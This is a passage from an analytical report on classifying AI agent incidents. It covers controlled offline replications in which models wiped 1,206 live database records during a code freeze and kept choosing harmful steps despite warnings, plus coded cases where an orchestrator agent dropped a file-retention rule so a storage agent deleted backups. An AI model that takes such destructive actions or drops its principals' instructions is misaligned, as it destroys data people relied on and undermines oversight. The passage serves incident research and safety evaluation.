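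The extra fields also might not make the final labels more reliable. An error in one answer can lead to a wrong label, which a coder who judges the whole case at once might avoid. A trial could test this by giving the same records to two groups of coders, one with the full procedure and one with only the four definitions. If the first group agreed no better on the labels, the procedure would be worth the extra work only if the information in the other fields was useful enough.

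### What a controlled replication can add

Experiments can narrow down some entries marked "unknown". ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a claim that a particular hazard led an agent to do harm. It builds two offline copies of the situation, meant to differ only in that hazard, and runs current models in both. A program then checks the files, messages or accounts for harm, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it did.

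**effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it**

The comparison works only if a deliberately reckless agent can cause the harm with the hazard present but not without it, and if ordinary work on the task leads the agent to the hazard. The builders also can't add any rule, pressure or hint that the report doesn't mention, and they must fill gaps with neutral details.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, at a cost of $3.28 each with five models. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The paper's headline figure is that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm. This combines 57 that did so in the main runs with the five models and 39 that did so only with older or weaker models, or after the researchers had changed the build.

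In the Replit replication, a user asks an agent to repair a search function during a code freeze. According to a file in the project, the tests and the live site share a database. Running the tests to check the repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Across the five models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the shared-database sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

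The models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 60 sessions with the shared database. Two commercial coding tools, one running GPT-5.6-sol and the other Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did no harm in three sessions each. Both models asked for permission because of the freeze. In the researchers' own set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three sessions, so most of the harm must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

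This gives a coder good evidence that separate databases would have prevented the loss, and that a model that asked first probably would have too. The coder can't use it to choose between misalignment and mistake, because it can't show what the original agent had read.

Replicating an incident can hint at what the agent knew, at least for the models tested. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from replications. In 64 of them, the agent had already seen output that showed the hazard, but it never named the hazard in its own text before acting. When the researchers added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. With a note of the same length about something else, the five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. A model that stops once someone explains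 the danger probably hadn't understood it, which favours classifying the incident as a mistake.

Other sessions look more like misalignment. In 42 of the 208 sessions that the researchers replayed from the harmful step, the model kept choosing that step even with a warning immediately before it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these. A model might still misunderstand a clear warning, so this doesn't prove that it knew the step was harmful.

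The method can also test how agents affect each other. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 agents posted requests for help on it. When the file listed a read-only archive instead, none of 70 agents did, although the board was still running. The researchers didn't try to rebuild the later break-in, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

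A replication can therefore settle whether a hazard produces the harm in the models tested, but it can't show what people wanted. In the hospital case, the honest manager and the one who wanted the scans destroyed send the same message, so a single replication would serve for both.

The result of a replication also depends on who builds it. Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rates of harm were similar, but the two versions agreed for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the harm recurred. A failed replication is even weaker evidence than a successful one, because the incident report may have left out whatever led the agent to the harmful step.

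### Two variants coded in full

In the dropped-rule variant, the files again had only numbers for names, and repeated runs again revealed the orchestrator's habit. The coder has the complete log.

| Link | Instruction received | Authority held | Information available | Action taken | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | None; he starts the chain | Can give the orchestrator tasks | That some files fall under a retention rule | Asks for a lower bill and tells the orchestrator to keep those files | None |
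| Orchestrator | Cut the bill by Friday; keep anything under a retention rule | Can delegate storage work | The manager's full message | Sends a summary without the rule | Yes, it leaves out the rule |
| Storage agent | Cut storage costs | Can list, move and delete files | The summary and the numbered files | Deletes the backups | None |

The coder infers that nobody intended harm, since the manager tried to protect the records. The coder establishes from the log that the orchestrator had the rule and that the storage agent didn't. Whether the orchestrator expected a deletion to follow is unknown. The coder also infers that either passing the rule on or requiring approval before the deletion would probably have prevented the loss.

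In the variant with two copies, two delegation chains meet. The coder again has both agents' logs but doesn't know how often the organisations update their inventories.

| Link | Instruction received | Authority held | Information available | Action taken | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | None; they start one chain | Can give the hospital's agent tasks | Unknown whether they knew of the company's plans | Ask the agent to free up space | None |
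| Hospital's agent | Delete files that the company also holds | Can delete the hospital's files | The company's inventory at noon | Deletes its copy at 12:01 | None |
| Manager | None; he starts the other chain | Can give the orchestrator tasks | Unknown whether he knew of the hospital's plans | Asks for a lower bill | None |
| Orchestrator | Cut the bill; delete only what the customer also holds | Can delegate storage work | The manager's message | Passes the instruction on | None |
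| Storage agent | Delete backups of files that the customer also holds | Can delete the company's backups | The hospital's inventory at noon | Deletes the last copy at 12:02 | Depends on whether a check at noon was enough |

Here too, the coder infers that nobody intended harm. The logs show that neither agent had information about the other's plan. It is harder to determine whether either organisation could reasonably have prevented the loss. Whether a second check at 12:02 would have saved the scans depends on how quickly the inventories updated. Either organisation could also have kept deleted files recoverable for a few days. If that was normal practice for this kind of storage, one party could reasonably have done it, and the harm isn't structural. The coder can look up both facts, but she should leave the structural label undetermined until she has.

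| Label | Orchestrator dropped the rule | Two agents deleted two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Misalignment | Yes, for the orchestrator (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Mistake | Yes, for the storage agent (inferred) | Yes, for the storage agent (inferred) |
| Structural risk | No (inferred) | Undetermined |

Without the repeated runs, coders would mark misalignment as undetermined in the first case. In the second case, the hospital's agent gets no label because its deletion did no harm while the company still had a copy.

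If the database shows only the label closest to the agent's decision, both incidents appear as mistakes by a storage agent. A developer who searched for mistakes would find both, though the remedy for one is work on the orchestrator and the remedy for the other is an agreement between the hospital and the company about who keeps the last copy.
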